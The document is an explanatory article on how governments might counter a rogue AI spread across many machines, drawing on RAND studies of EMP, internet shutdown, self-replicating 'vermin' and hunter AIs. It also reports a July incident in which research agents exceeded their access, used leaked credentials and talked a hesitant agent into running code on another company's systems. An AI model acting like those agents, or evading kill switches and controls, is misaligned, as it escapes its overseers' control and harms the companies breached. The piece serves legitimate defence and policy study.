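The victim may not know whom to contact. When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one. OpenAI made the connection four days later, and only because both companies had been tracking the same stolen credentials. A victim can contain an attack without knowing its source, as Hugging Face did, but the attacker can then attack another target.

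### A rogue AI on machines around the world

The hardest case is a rogue AI that has copied itself to computers in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes the AI threatens human survival or the continuity of government, so he considers measures that would be absurd against a lesser threat. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks these would usually be better if the targets were known.

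One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers, and the damage to power grids would hurt people badly. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

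Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably would not work. The United States has the most influence over the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers have their headquarters there. But if the system were shut down, stored copies would keep much of it working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would require disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key cables could disrupt most traffic, though a good deal would take other routes.

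Shutting down the internet would slow a rogue AI's spread but would not remove it from any machine. People would then have to organise the clean-up without internet access.

### Digital vermin

Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. One is digital vermin, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist and compares the programs to an invasive pest let loose in an ecosystem that another species is taking over.

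Vermin could be very simple programs that slow a rogue AI without having to find or understand it. If nine copies of the vermin and one copy of the rogue AI shared a processor equally, the rogue AI would get a tenth of the computing time. But they would also slow any hospital or power station software on the same machine, and a rogue AI that controlled the machine could delete the vermin.

For this reason, Vermeer thinks the vermin would have to be skilled at breaking into computers and able to rewrite themselves as the rogue AI learned to remove them. Rewriting themselves would require intelligence, or at least evolution. Ideally, he would include a kill switch so that people could remove the vermin afterwards, but he treats it as optional because stopping the rogue AI matters more than cleaning up, and the AI might discover the switch and use it.

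A kill switch is also unreliable in a program that evolves. A copy that loses the switch through a random change is no worse at spreading, and only copies without the switch survive when people press it. The more freely such a program can change, the less anyone should rely on being able to stop it.

Even successful vermin would only slow the rogue AI down. Like the original virus throttle, they would lower β, the rate of spread, but leave γ, the rate of removal, at zero. Stopping the rogue AI would also require a way to remove it from the machines it controls.

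### Hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's other tool, hunter/killer AI, would track the rogue AI across computer networks and delete it from each machine it had taken over. Welchia, a worm that spread to remove the Blaster worm, was a crude precursor. Blaster did not fight back, but a rogue AI would hide, adapt and attack the program hunting it.

Vermeer lists three requirements for an AI that hunts rogue AIs. It must be able to break into machines and stay there, disrupt or remove an adaptable opponent, and remain under human control or reliably share human aims. He considers the first requirement realistic, because the rogue AI would already have shown that an AI can do it. He worries that the other two may be incompatible, because the hunter may need the rogue AI's independence to win, and that independence may make it a second rogue AI.

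The July attack partly supports the second half of this dilemma. OpenAI had trained the main research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, two abilities that a hunter would need. OpenAI found that persistence made the misbehaviour worse, because agents that could not solve a task kept trying riskier methods. The agents also adopted each other's goals too easily. When one agent paused because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. A rogue AI could try to persuade hunters in the same way.

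How much a constraint weakens the hunter depends on the constraint. Suppose each copy of the rogue AI initially takes over one new machine every 10 hours. The hunter then has to clear a machine in less than 10 hours on average for the infection to die out. If it is slower, and the rogue AI can retake machines that the hunter has cleared, the infection settles at a level where new infections match removals. Setting β*i*(1 − *i*) equal to γ*i* gives that level:

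*i* = 1 − γ/β

Now suppose a free hunter needs 6 hours per machine, and a constrained one must also wait 12 hours for a person to approve each removal. All of these times are invented.

| Hunter | Average time to clear a machine | Share of vulnerable machines the rogue AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Free to act | 6 hours | None |
| Waits for approval | 18 hours | 44 per cent |
| Waits for approval, but has unlimited computing power | 12 hours | 17 per cent |
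| Waits for approval, while something else halves the rogue AI's rate of spread | 18 hours | None |

The wait turns a certain victory into a permanent stalemate. But people could control the hunter with much less delay. They could test a removal method on captured copies of the rogue AI, approve it once, and let the hunter use only that method. They could also forbid the hunter to copy itself or change its own code. A hunter limited in these ways might keep most of its speed, but if the rogue AI found a way round the approved methods, the hunter couldn't remove it until people had tested another.

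The equation doesn't account for both sides learning, which is the most important part of the contest. It still shows why a hunter that is only slightly too slow is a serious failure. A worm that keeps 17 per cent of its machines is a nuisance, but a rogue AI that kept as many could use them to prepare its next attack.

### Whole data centres against stolen computers

Vermeer also argues that a rogue AI would have to find computing power on hijacked devices whose owners would resist, while governments could give the hunter entire data centres. If an AI's abilities depend on how much computing power it has, this advantage could make up for the constraints on the hunter.

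An automated defender would have an advantage over an escaped AI scattered across office computers and phones. Large models need a lot of fast memory, and splitting one across thousands of devices with slow connections would make it much slower. The defender could also analyse many captured copies of the AI at once and test removal methods before using them.

However, more computing power does not shorten the wait for access to a machine or for an owner's agreement. In the example, the hunter waits 12 hours for approval even with unlimited computing power, and the rogue AI survives.

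The rogue AI might also get into data centres. The July agents started in one, and while trying to pass a test they gained administrator access to groups of machines at OpenAI and Hugging Face. A rogue AI that could do this on purpose would not be limited to scavenging. It would also have a strong reason to attack the data centres that ran the hunter.

More computing power makes a constrained hunter AI stronger, but if the constraints fail, an expert attacker will be running in data centres that governments have handed over to it. It is therefore safest to give the extra computing power to a hunter that does most of its reasoning in one place and sends out simple removal programs, because people could still stop it by shutting down a few known data centres. IBM's digital immune system had a similar design. It did its analysis centrally and used fixed cures on customers' machines.

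Such a hunter would need a working internet, which limits how Vermeer's options can be combined. He suggests using the AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and using the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. But a hunter in a data centre cannot reach distant machines after a shutdown, so officials would have to be confident that it had finished most of its work before ordering one. The pulse could destroy the hunter's own computers and their power supply.

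### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

All of these responses assume that officials know they are fighting a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran to see how the US government might react to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In each of the four runs, participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response.

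The participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. If China had launched the attack, the United States might threaten retaliation or disable Chinese servers. If a rogue AI had launched it from hijacked machines in China, the United States would need Chinese officials to help shut those machines down, and retaliation would make that help much less likely. Threats would also not deter an AI that was indifferent to them.

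The participants therefore considered it very important to identify the attacker quickly. The Hugging Face case suggests this could be hard. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended, even though the agents had made no serious effort to frame anyone else. A rogue AI trying to provoke a conflict between two countries could plant evidence against one of them.

The difficulty of identifying an attacker is a strong reason to limit automatic responses to the defender's own systems. A power company can quarantine its own computers without knowing who is attacking them and without committing its government to anything. A program that strikes back at foreign servers in effect determines who the enemy is, and that decision should be left to officials. Automatic containment can give them time to find out who is responsible.

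Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible. The scenario partly determined that conclusion, because it began with the AI already spread across a great many systems. Four runs of a role-playing exercise are also better evidence of how officials might argue than of what would work. The participants still sensibly prioritised faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

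### Hardening the world against a takeover

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a more ambitious proposal for resilience. The older idea for containing an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, was to confine it where its developers built it. The alternative is to protect the rest of the world so well that a superintelligence fails when it tries to do harm.

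Training one model to be safe does not stop a criminal, a hostile state or a company seeking power from training another to obey harmful orders. Strong defences would protect against all of them, without officials having to identify the attacker first. Even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related argument about rivalry between countries. It argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for fast-changing attacks by adversaries, whether or not the country wins the race to build the most advanced AI. The paper is mostly about war and escalation, but many of the same protections would help against a rogue AI.

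One objection is that a superintelligence would find weaknesses its human opponents had missed. The July agents, which were far from superintelligent, found several previously unknown flaws at two technically strong companies. A superintelligence could also persuade or bribe people to let it in, and repairing computers would not prevent that. Vermeer concludes that if nobody can reliably defeat a rogue AI once it has spread, preventing it from spreading matters most.

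The July attack also gives some support to the case for hardening. The agents relied heavily on 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left in a public dataset, and on a shared server that linked test machines to the internet. Better credential handling and stricter network segmentation could have blocked several of their routes. OpenAI still considers these basics vital, but warns against assuming that any single protection is fully reliable.

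Much of the disagreement is about how complete the hardening has to be. Making open-weight superintelligence harmless would require protecting nearly everything that matters, including power grids, laboratories and the people who run them. Nothing in the record of network defence suggests that such protection is close. A country that relied on hardening and stopped trying to prevent dangerous AI would be taking a very large risk.

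Partial hardening can still be very valuable. If the rogue AI in the earlier example searches for targets at random, securing half of the vulnerable machines halves its rate of spread. This gives the hunter 20 hours to clear each machine instead of 10, so it can win even if people must approve every removal. Digital vermin could in theory slow the spread just as much, but a secured machine keeps doing its normal work and cannot run out of control.
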